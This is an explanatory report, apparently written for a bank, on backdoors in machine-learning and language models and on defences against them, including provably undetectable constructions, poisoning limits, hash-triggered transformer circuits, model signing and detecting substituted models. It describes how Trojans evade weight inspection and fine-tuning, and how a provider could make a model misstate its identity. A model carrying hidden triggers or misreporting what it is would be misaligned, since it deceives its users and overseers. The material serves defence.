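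Partial triggers may be the most useful idea for the bank. DIET's features include short strings of characters, so a Trojan trained on "Harrow Recovery" might also respond to "Harrow" alone or to a misspelling. Testing single words could therefore expose a two-word trigger. A customer who lost a card in Harrow, a district of London, might also activate the Trojan by accident, so staff who investigate a wrongly handled complaint should resubmit it without the place name.

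## A proof that some Trojans cannot be detected

All the detectors described so far miss some Trojans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain models no practical test can find every Trojan, as long as some widely trusted assumptions in cryptography hold.

Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. The company then sells this service to applicants. The key holder can turn any application into a trigger, rather than relying on a fixed phrase like "Harrow Recovery".

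### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer follows an agreed training method. An attacker follows a different procedure, which produces a model and a key. A tester receives a model made in one of these two ways and has to say whether it contains a Trojan. The Trojan is undetectable if every efficient test *A* satisfies this condition:

$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{Trojaned model})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{honest model})=1]\right|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

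*A* outputs 1 when it reports a Trojan, and the left-hand side is its advantage. A detector that flags 90 per cent of Trojaned models and 10 per cent of honest ones has an advantage of 0.8, while guessing has an advantage of 0. The security parameter *n* sets the strength of the cryptography, much as key length does. A negligible quantity shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. One example is 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ when *n* is 128.

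An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Such a test doesn't have time to try every possible key, but a tester with unlimited time might still detect the Trojan.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for two kinds of tester. A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, while a white-box tester also sees the weights and training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box tester can run every check a black-box tester can, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

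### A signature hidden in the input

The black-box construction works on any model. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and chooses a secret pattern of *n* bits. An added part of the network checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all *n* results match the pattern, the added part replaces the model's output with the attacker's answer.

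With 20 groups, an input has about a one in a million chance of matching a randomly chosen pattern. But the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. The attacker uses one more number to choose the network's answer.

Anyone who reads the weights can find the pattern and use it too, so the full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. Signatures usually protect files, but here a valid signature is the trigger. The network contains a public key for checking signatures, and the attacker keeps the private key. The Trojaned model works like this:

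$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *h* is the original model, *w* is the main part of the input, and *y* is a bit that selects the attacker's answer (0 for +1, 1 for −1). The signature, σ, occupies a part of the input that the attacker can change without attracting attention. A black-box tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ.

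This result assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Seeing earlier triggers doesn't help an outsider make a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

The construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. A white-box tester might notice it and reject the model, but still couldn't produce a trigger. In a chatbot, a signature might also appear in the conversation logs as a long string of random-looking characters, unless the attacker disguised it in the choice of words or the spacing.

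Further training may not remove such a Trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can run three copies of a network side by side and output the majority answer. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the output. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts weights according to the effect of such small changes, so it leaves every weight as it was. A bank that fine-tuned this network would have good reason to be suspicious, since its own training would have no effect.

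### Random numbers that contain a key

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The trainer gives each hidden unit a list of weights, *g*, drawn at random from a bell curve, and a random shift, *b*. For an input *x*, the unit computes:

$$\phi(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\bigr)$$

Training determines only how much each unit counts towards the total and leaves *g* and *b* unchanged. The sign of the total is the model's answer.

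The attacker uses the agreed data and changes only one step of this method, drawing the lists *g* from a different source so that *g* · *k*, where *k* is the secret key, is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose *g* · *x* + *b* is 0.1 for one unit, so its output is cos(36°), or 0.81. If *g* · *k* is 3.5, adding the key raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes −0.81. The same happens in every unit, so the total changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval.

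Along the direction of the key, the attacker's numbers lie in thin layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". A tester who doesn't know the direction can't efficiently tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones. This holds if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of a grid. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions.

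The proof works by contradiction. If somebody had an efficient test for the Trojan, they could take random numbers of unknown origin, train a network with them in the usual way and apply the test. The result would reveal whether the numbers contained a key, which is infeasible to determine under the lattice assumption. The guarantee holds even if the trainer hands over all the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar Trojan for another simple kind of network. Keeping this Trojan hidden depends on how hard it is to find a faint pattern in a few of many noisy measurements.

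A practical weakness of the Fourier construction is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key may also give the attacker little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model at least as well as the key does. The proof therefore shows that an attacker can hide a key in this network, but not that the key lets the attacker do anything an outsider can't.

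### Does this make inspection useless?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume that it may contain a Trojan. It is tempting to go further and claim that inspecting a chatbot's weights can never be enough. That argument needs four premises:

1. An attacker can plant a Trojan that no efficient test of the weights can detect.
2. This is possible with the methods used to train chatbots.
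3. The attacker controls the training.
4. The defender has no evidence except the weights.

The first premise, the lattice assumption, is unproven but well supported. Cryptographers have studied it intensively, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that breaking such assumptions would have consequences throughout computing. But the theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, so it doesn't by itself establish how large a particular network must be to resist a determined tester.

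The second premise is the weakest. The white-box proofs of 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. Training adjusts weights throughout the network in both the bank's DIET classifier and large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a Trojan hidden in the starting weights could survive such training. A chatbot user also types words, so an attacker couldn't add a list of small numbers directly to the input and would have to find a message that the network converts into the right numbers.

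Later researchers have extended the result, but not yet to ordinary chatbots. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers already trained classifiers with several layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) includes language models, but its method relies on scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can recover how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical, and add that in that work even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

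Bogdanov and colleagues' own Trojan works in deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and reduces *n* input numbers to a much smaller set of *m* numbers. The later layers must also roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage in detecting the Trojan of at most about √(*m*/*n*), leaving aside less important factors. If the layer reduces 1,000,000 numbers to 100, this limit is about 0.01, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The Trojan lets the attacker make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, but the attacker can't choose that output as the loan company could.

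The theorem doesn't cover chatbots, so it leaves open how hard Trojans in them are to find. No detector has been proven to find every Trojan in a chatbot. There is no known case of a provably undetectable Trojan in a chatbot in use, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful one would be hard to discover.

The third premise depends on who trains the model. A contractor who trains the bank's bot may be able to choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, and that the trainer could then prove it had followed the agreed method. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training. The proof also helps less if the bank is paying the contractor to choose the method.

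When the bank trains its Rasa bot itself, the fraudster behind Harrow Recovery can influence only the training examples. A recent result suggests that this isn't enough control to create a cryptographically protected trigger.

The fourth premise is often false. The bank may have the publisher's original file to compare with, or it may have trained the model itself. It can also refuse any model whose construction it doesn't understand. The theorem limits tests for telling honest models from Trojaned ones made by the same method, but the bank can reject both without telling them apart.

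### Why poisoning is more limited

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examined attackers who can affect the model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attack works only if the training program learns from the examples a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program to learn that rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

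Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model to recognise triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to identify them. The table shows how accurately the attacker's and defender's models classified new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

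| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Even under the second rule, the attacker's models could tell most of their training examples apart by memorising them, but they couldn't recognise new triggers. The attacker therefore had to keep the rule secret, but also had to use one the model could learn.

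This is encouraging for the bank, but the defender in the experiment received representative triggers with correct labels. The bank won't have these until customers report enough mishandled complaints. Kaneko also tried labels obtained by running the Trojaned model through PICCOLO, the trigger-reconstruction method tested in TrojAI. The Trojans in this test activated only when all of several chosen strings appeared. Reconstruction generally worked for up to eight strings, but when there were ten, most attempts failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy with 10,000 examples.

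The result also concerns working out the trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a model has a Trojan.

### Cryptographic circuits in a language model

An attacker who can write directly to the weights doesn't have this problem. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues put cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer language model, so the model doesn't have to learn them from examples. Kaneko describes this as compiling the functions into the weights, much as a programmer turns source code into a program.

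As a simplified example, suppose part of the bank's language model computes the hash of each message and compares it with a stored hash. If they match, the model gives the fraudster's telephone number. Someone who reads the weights may find the stored hash, but can't feasibly recover the trigger phrase from it if the phrase is long and random. Trying similar phrases doesn't help, because changing one letter produces an unrelated hash.

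According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attempt to activate these Trojans can succeed, even with full access to the weights, but the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. The circuit that checks for the hidden trigger may still be visible, so a tester might notice an unusual structure in the weights without ever seeing what it does.

Such a Trojan would defeat methods that reconstruct the trigger or exploit partial triggers, including part of Microsoft's scanner. The bank would do better to look for unexplained structure, ideally by comparing the weights with the publisher's original. If it found a circuit that nobody could explain, it could reject the model without knowing the trigger.

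### Removing a Trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial defense against undetectable Trojans. The paper compares its approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The methods need only the model's answers, so it doesn't matter how well an attacker has hidden a Trojan in the weights.

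The idea comes from older work on programs that make occasional mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around between 99 and 0, and gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of problems. You want to know 37 + 45 but don't trust the program on that problem. You can pick a random number, say 68, and ask the program for 37 + 68, which is 5, and 45 − 68, which is 77. You then ask it for 5 + 77, which is 82, the answer to 37 + 45.

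All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time. If you repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result, you will almost certainly get the right answer, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input plus two, and an attacker has changed the model's answer for an input of 10. The defender instead tries 4 and 6 and gets 14 and 20. A straight line through these points gives the correct answer at 10, which is 32. When the model takes several numbers as input, the defender picks random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats the calculation for several lines and takes the median. Each point looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker would have to corrupt many ordinary answers to spoil the calculation, which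 an accuracy test would expose.

The guarantee has two main conditions. First, the model must be accurate on typical inputs, which the defender can check with a random sample. Second, the correct answers must follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly straight-line relationship, which the defender usually has to assume. The attacker may control the model but not the facts it is supposed to predict.

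The accuracy condition can be hard to meet. The basic method for straight-line relationships multiplies the permitted error by 20 times the number of inputs. For a model with 100 inputs, the original predictions would have to be within 50p on most cases to guarantee a repaired prediction within £1,000. A refined version has smaller errors but also assumes that any noise in the correct answers is harmless.

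Another method produces a complete clean model for some yes-or-no questions, including those that a short decision tree can answer. It queries the suspicious model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their effects again using the defender's own labelled examples, so the attacker's choices no longer influence the result.

The bank can't yet apply these methods to its chatbot. No known formula connects "someone stole my wallet" with the right intent, and there is no obvious way to replace that message with random messages whose answers combine to give the correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

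A simpler idea is to have the bot answer several rewordings of each message and use the most common answer. This resembles randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input. The 2022 paper found that smoothing works as a defence only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change. Goldwasser and colleagues are more critical of smoothing because an attacker can corrupt all the inputs close to a target. If every rewording of a complaint still mentions Harrow Recovery, the bot could give the same wrong answer each time.

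The bank can still remove a Trojan without detecting it by retraining the model from scratch on clean examples. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as the obvious alternative to their own methods, which must therefore cost less. The bank can afford to retrain a small Rasa bot but not a large language model, so with a large language model it depends much more on knowing who trained the weights.

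## Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard

The bank can use a digital signature to identify who vouched for a model. Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades. A chatbot is harder to sign as a unit, because it often consists of many files.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format that June, which works with models of any type and size.

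### From a folder of files to one signature

The signing program first computes a hash of every file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file unpredictably changes about half the bits of the hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so an attacker can't feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

The program then writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths, each with its hash. Finally, it signs the manifest:

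$$M = \{(n_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (n_k, H(f_k))\}, \qquad s = \text{Sign}(d, M)$$

Here *nᵢ* is the name of a file, *fᵢ* is its contents, *H* is the hash function and *d* is the signer's private key. The signature *s* covers the whole list *M*. The program saves *M* and *s* in a separate file and does not change the model.

Before loading the model, the recipient's program makes three checks:

1. The signature matches the manifest.
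2. The signer is someone the recipient has decided to accept.
3. Every file has the hash in the manifest, and no file is missing or extra.

An attacker who changes the weights can also update the hash in the manifest, but this invalidates the signature. If they re-sign the manifest with their own key, the signer will not be the one the verifier expects.

The manifest should list everything that affects the bot. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign only the weights, because attackers can still change the templates and other settings. Signing the whole release and checking it before use prevents that attack.

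### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A developer can sign with a key that lasts for years, which is simple and works on a network with no internet connection. But someone has to keep the private key safe and replace it if someone steals it, and Google (2025) says the average developer would rather avoid that job.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. For a model that an automated pipeline trains, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes roughly these steps:

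1. The pipeline sends Sigstore a token that proves its identity.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to this identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The pipeline signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. The log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones.
4. The pipeline publishes the model with the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.

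Users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

Users verifying a model must still specify whose signature they expect. Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can sign a model through Sigstore, so an attacker could produce a valid signature from an account whose name is a misspelling of the real signer's. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, therefore tells users to check for a particular IBM address.

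The public log also shows outsiders when the bank signs something and under which identity. To avoid this, the bank can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then only its own staff can watch the log for suspicious entries.

### What signing costs

Sigstore timed an early version of its program, with a single run on each of two machines. With the faster of two hashing methods, a server with 48 virtual processors signed a 14-gigabyte model in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8. A machine with two virtual processors took about two minutes for each step. A 215-megabyte model took less than two seconds on either machine, so signing a Rasa archive of that size would take the bank very little time.

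With large models, the timing of the check matters more. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) compared hashing a model while it downloads with hashing it afterwards. The table gives median times in seconds.

| Model size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 | 190.4 | 203.6 |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 | 2,219.8 | 3,406.8 |

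Hashing during the download added almost no time, but hashing the larger model afterwards added almost 20 minutes because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. Kliukovkin didn't time the signature check itself. With Sigstore, the check can involve connecting to its servers, but the time it takes doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026 some large publishers were signing their models. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, while IBM still calls its signatures experimental. Google and Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, built a prototype that signs a model automatically when someone uploads it. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) calls this an integration, but the work it describes is an experiment. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labelled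 the signing program "alpha", which usually means that developers expect further changes.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. These signatures, which predated the OpenSSF format, identified who had made each change.

Signatures protect a model only if they are checked, and checking is further behind than signing. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it as the starting point for another model. But Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that operators still had to set up the check on their servers by hand. He has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models, and the project's developers were still reviewing the design.

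### Signing the bank's Rasa bot

The bank's build pipeline could put each new archive in a folder with the code for custom actions, which Rasa leaves out of the archive. It would add a text file with the bot's name and a release number, then sign the whole folder.

On the server, a small start-up program would hold the pipeline's identity and the lowest acceptable release number. It would make the three checks, compare the name and release number, and only then start Rasa. The release number has to be inside the signed folder, or an attacker could write a higher number next to an old archive. The lowest acceptable number has to be kept where someone with access to the storage can't change it.

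Suppose the current release is number 41 and the server accepts nothing older. The table shows what happens in four cases.

| What happened | Hashes match? | Accepted signer? | Current release? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed one weight | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Someone swapped the whole archive and signed the substitute | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Someone restored release 12 with its original signature | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
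| The training examples contained the false Harrow Recovery complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loaded |

In the first case, even changing a value from 0.50 to 0.51 gives the archive a different hash, so the server can refuse the archive without knowing what the change does.

Release 12, with the telephone number that now belongs to somebody else, passes every check except the release check. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker could also substitute a different model from the same signer, such as an unfinished test version of the bot. The server should therefore check the model's name as well.

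Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends accepting only signatures with a recent date. For the bank, this is a cruder test than checking the release number, because it could reject a bot that hasn't needed an update for a year.

The poisoned archive loads because the bank's own pipeline made and signed it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, argues that signing tools exist to show whether a file was ever the right one, which a stored hash can't do. But they can only show that the file came from the right place, not that it is harmless.

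The start-up program must also reject the folder if the signature is missing or the check crashes, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete a signature. This rule lets the same attacker stop the bot from starting, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable trade-off. The bank could reduce the disruption by keeping a verified copy of the current release on the server.

### Loading the same file that was checked

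A signature check doesn't protect a server that checks one copy of a model file and loads another. Hugging Face's Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a similar problem. The security company Zafran published the details on 27 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

Some model repositories contain Python code, which Diffusers is supposed to run only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The library downloaded each model with two separate requests. After the first request, it checked whether the configuration file called for custom code. It then made the second request and loaded the files from that one.

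CVE-2026-45804 let an attacker change the configuration between the two requests, so that the library ran code it had never checked. Zafran measured the gap between the requests at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a computer downloaded the model. The risk to any one user was therefore small. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, at an even rate, a single change would catch an average of 0.035 of them. But Zafran noted that an attacker with a popular repository could expect to catch someone eventually.

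The other flaws didn't depend on timing. In CVE-2026-44827, the loader looked for a code file that the check ignored. CVE-2026-44513 covered three more ways around the check, one of which worked on models the user had already saved locally. The Hacker News gives both a severity of 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the timing flaw. Hugging Face fixed all of them on 1 May, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

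The bank's bot doesn't use Diffusers, but its start-up program could make the same mistake by verifying an archive and then having Rasa download it again. The program should download the archive once, verify that copy and give Rasa its path. No other program should be able to write to the folder that holds the copy, or to the temporary folder where Rasa unpacks it.

This gap is harder to close in large systems. In Kliukovkin's design, other programs that share the model's storage could still alter the files after the check, and the check doesn't run again if only the model's program restarts. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) worry about the transfer of a verified model from the main processor to the graphics processor. They propose computing the hashes on the graphics processor itself, but the strongest version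 of their design depends on newer Intel hardware.

### AIBoMGen: a record of the training

A signed statement can cover more than the contents of a file. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) distinguishes integrity claims, which tie a model to a hash, from provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced the model. A signer can also vouch for a property of the model, such as its score on a particular test.

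*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that produces provenance claims automatically. Developers often describe their own models on a web page that anyone with access can edit. The AIBoMGen platform monitors the training and generates the description itself, so nobody has to rely on the developer's honesty.

Users upload the data, any base model and the training settings to the platform, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment and hashes all the inputs and outputs. It then signs a record of the training step and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of everything that went into the model. Anyone with these documents can ask the platform to recompute the hash of a dataset or model and compare it with the recorded one.

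Producing the documents took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was 2.9 per cent of a 13.5-second training run and less than 0.2 per cent of one that took almost four minutes. The greater drawback is that the prototype restricts users to a few kinds of TensorFlow model.

Vandendriessche and colleagues claim that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to every file. Their evidence is an analysis of possible attacks, and they don't report how many changes they tried or how many the platform detected. The claim is believable for files altered after training, since any change alters the hash. It is less certain if an attacker breaks out of the container, finds a flaw in the platform or steals its signing key, all of which the researchers acknowledge as risks.

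The AIBoMGen paper also accepts that poisoned data in a valid format would pass, although the record would later show which releases were trained on it. The bank can get most of this benefit without AIBoMGen by having its pipeline add the hashes of the training files, the configuration and the version of Rasa to the signed folder.

Such records are unusual. Companies rarely document how they alter the models they download, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's toolkit tries to recover part of the history by comparing features of the weights that survive fine-tuning. It could help the bank check a contractor's claim about which base model a bot came from, but it could not show what the contractor taught the bot.

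### Building the model twice

A complete record lets someone else repeat the process and check whether they get the same file. This is already common for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that more than 96 per cent of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, are identical when rebuilt.

Liu and Tsai tried the same with GGUF files. Whoever quantizes a company's weights can sign the resulting file, but the only way to confirm that it is a faithful conversion of the original is to rebuild it.

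Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories, and none recorded enough about the software and hardware used for the conversion. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any files of the most common 4-bit type. After Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on ordinary PC processors, and five matched on ARM processors.

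One of these settings controls rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60, or 0.01. If it does both steps before rounding, it gets 0.0088. Differences like this can change the stored weights, so two honest people can produce different files from the same model. A compiler setting that rounds after each step removed the problem on every platform tested and made the model's perplexity only 0.06 per cent worse.

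Training is harder to repeat than quantization because it usually also involves random numbers. If the bank can control these and repeats the training of its Rasa bot, it should compare the saved weights rather than the whole archives, because an archive can also store when its files were made.

If two separately managed machines produce identical weights, an attacker would have had to compromise both in the same way to tamper with the build. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since a small software difference could explain it. Neither machine would expose the Harrow Recovery complaints. An attacker can also prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, and an honest rebuild would reproduce that behaviour.

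### Stolen keys and insiders

A server can't tell whether the bank or a thief used a signing key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that this is true even of keys kept in protected hardware, if an attacker extracts one. Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign models until the bank notices and removes the key from every server's list.

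With Sigstore, the thief needs to steal a login token or take over the pipeline. A stolen token should work only briefly, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access. A compromised pipeline is worse, because its signatures are genuine. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) likewise notes that when an automated workflow can publish software under its own identity, whoever controls the workflow can publish a malicious release.

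Sigstore overstates what its public log does when it suggests that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models in a company's name. The log makes the signature visible, but somebody has to look for it, and the server may already have loaded the model by then. The bank should have a program that compares the log with its list of planned releases and raises an alarm if it finds a release that isn't on the list.

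The bank can also limit who can sign. An identity from GitHub's build service includes the project, the workflow and the branch (a separate line of development). The server can accept only models signed by the release workflow on the main branch, and refuse those signed by individual employees or built from an experimental branch. If every change to the main branch needs a second person's approval, an insider can get a malicious change through only if a colleague colludes or reviews it carelessly. Changes to the training examples should need the same approval.

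If a theft happens, the bank should remove the old identity from the server's list, rebuild the bot on a clean machine and sign it under a new identity.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency published the non-binding guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The document advises organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has altered it, and to store the hashes of every release securely.

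Under the same guidance, organisations should prepare to return quickly to an earlier version if an update fails. The bank can do this while still refusing old releases. If release 41 goes wrong, staff can check the archive from release 40, put it in a new folder as release 42 and sign it again. An attacker who only has access to the storage can't re-sign an old release.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it applies only to high-risk systems. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components where appropriate. It doesn't mention signatures, so signing is one possible way to meet part of this requirement.

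These rules don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

An ordinary customer-service bot isn't high-risk, even if it reads out balances or blocks lost cards. Article 15 would apply if the bank offered the service in the EU and let the bot decide whether a customer was creditworthy enough for a loan.

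## Auditing which model is running

The people who run a server can check a signature to confirm that they are loading the right file, but their customers see only the answers. Suppose the bank stops hosting the language model behind its newer bot and pays a provider to run it. The provider could answer the bank's customers with a cheaper model even if the publisher's signed file is intact. The bank's own Rasa server can also run something other than the approved archive, since it can load a model in several ways.

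### What a customer can tell from the answers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a customer might catch a provider that substitutes another model. The substitute could be a smaller model, one from another family, a fine-tuned version or a quantized copy. Most of the experiments used quantized copies that store each weight in 8 bits (INT8 or FP8) and behave almost like the original.

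| Method | What the customer compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The writing style of the two models | 49 to 52 per cent correct on 8-bit copies, where guessing scores 50 |
| Asking the model what it is | Its answer and the advertised name | At best the family and developer, not the size or precision |
| Benchmarks | Scores on four public tests | Original and 8-bit copy usually close |
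| Exact wording | Answers generated without randomness | No exact match with the customer's own copy in 100 queries |
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from each model | Rarely detected 8-bit copies of smaller models |
| Log probabilities | The probability of each token | Strongest signal from software, but often unavailable |

In earlier research, the same kind of text classifier had told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80 per cent of the time. It could therefore help expose a swap to another company's model, but it couldn't detect rounded weights. Benchmarks were little better at detecting rounding. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 78.2 for the original, and beat the original on a set of hard science questions.

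A dishonest provider can also interfere with the tests. It can add a hidden instruction telling the model to call itself Llama, or recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. If it keeps its temperature setting secret, it can blame a poor score on a high temperature, which makes the model choose tokens more randomly.

Log probabilities are harder to imitate because they depend directly on the weights. The customer runs the genuine model and compares its log probabilities with those the service reports. But Cai and colleagues found that software and graphics processors can change the values slightly even when the weights are the same. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers they listed returned no log probabilities. Customers also can't make the comparison for a closed model, because they can't obtain its weights.

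### Comparing two samples of answers

The statistical test in the table comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy and to the service, then compares the two collections of answers:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

*P* is the collection of answers from the trusted copy, and *Q* is the collection from the service. *k̄* is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 positions on average, two from the service match in 22, and one from each match in 15. The result is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the models were identical, it would be close to zero.

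To judge whether 12 is large, the customer can shuffle all the answers into two random piles and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a result of 12 or more, the test detects a difference.

The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Power is the share of altered models that a test detects. The alterations included quantization and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider adds to text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap of one model for another except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

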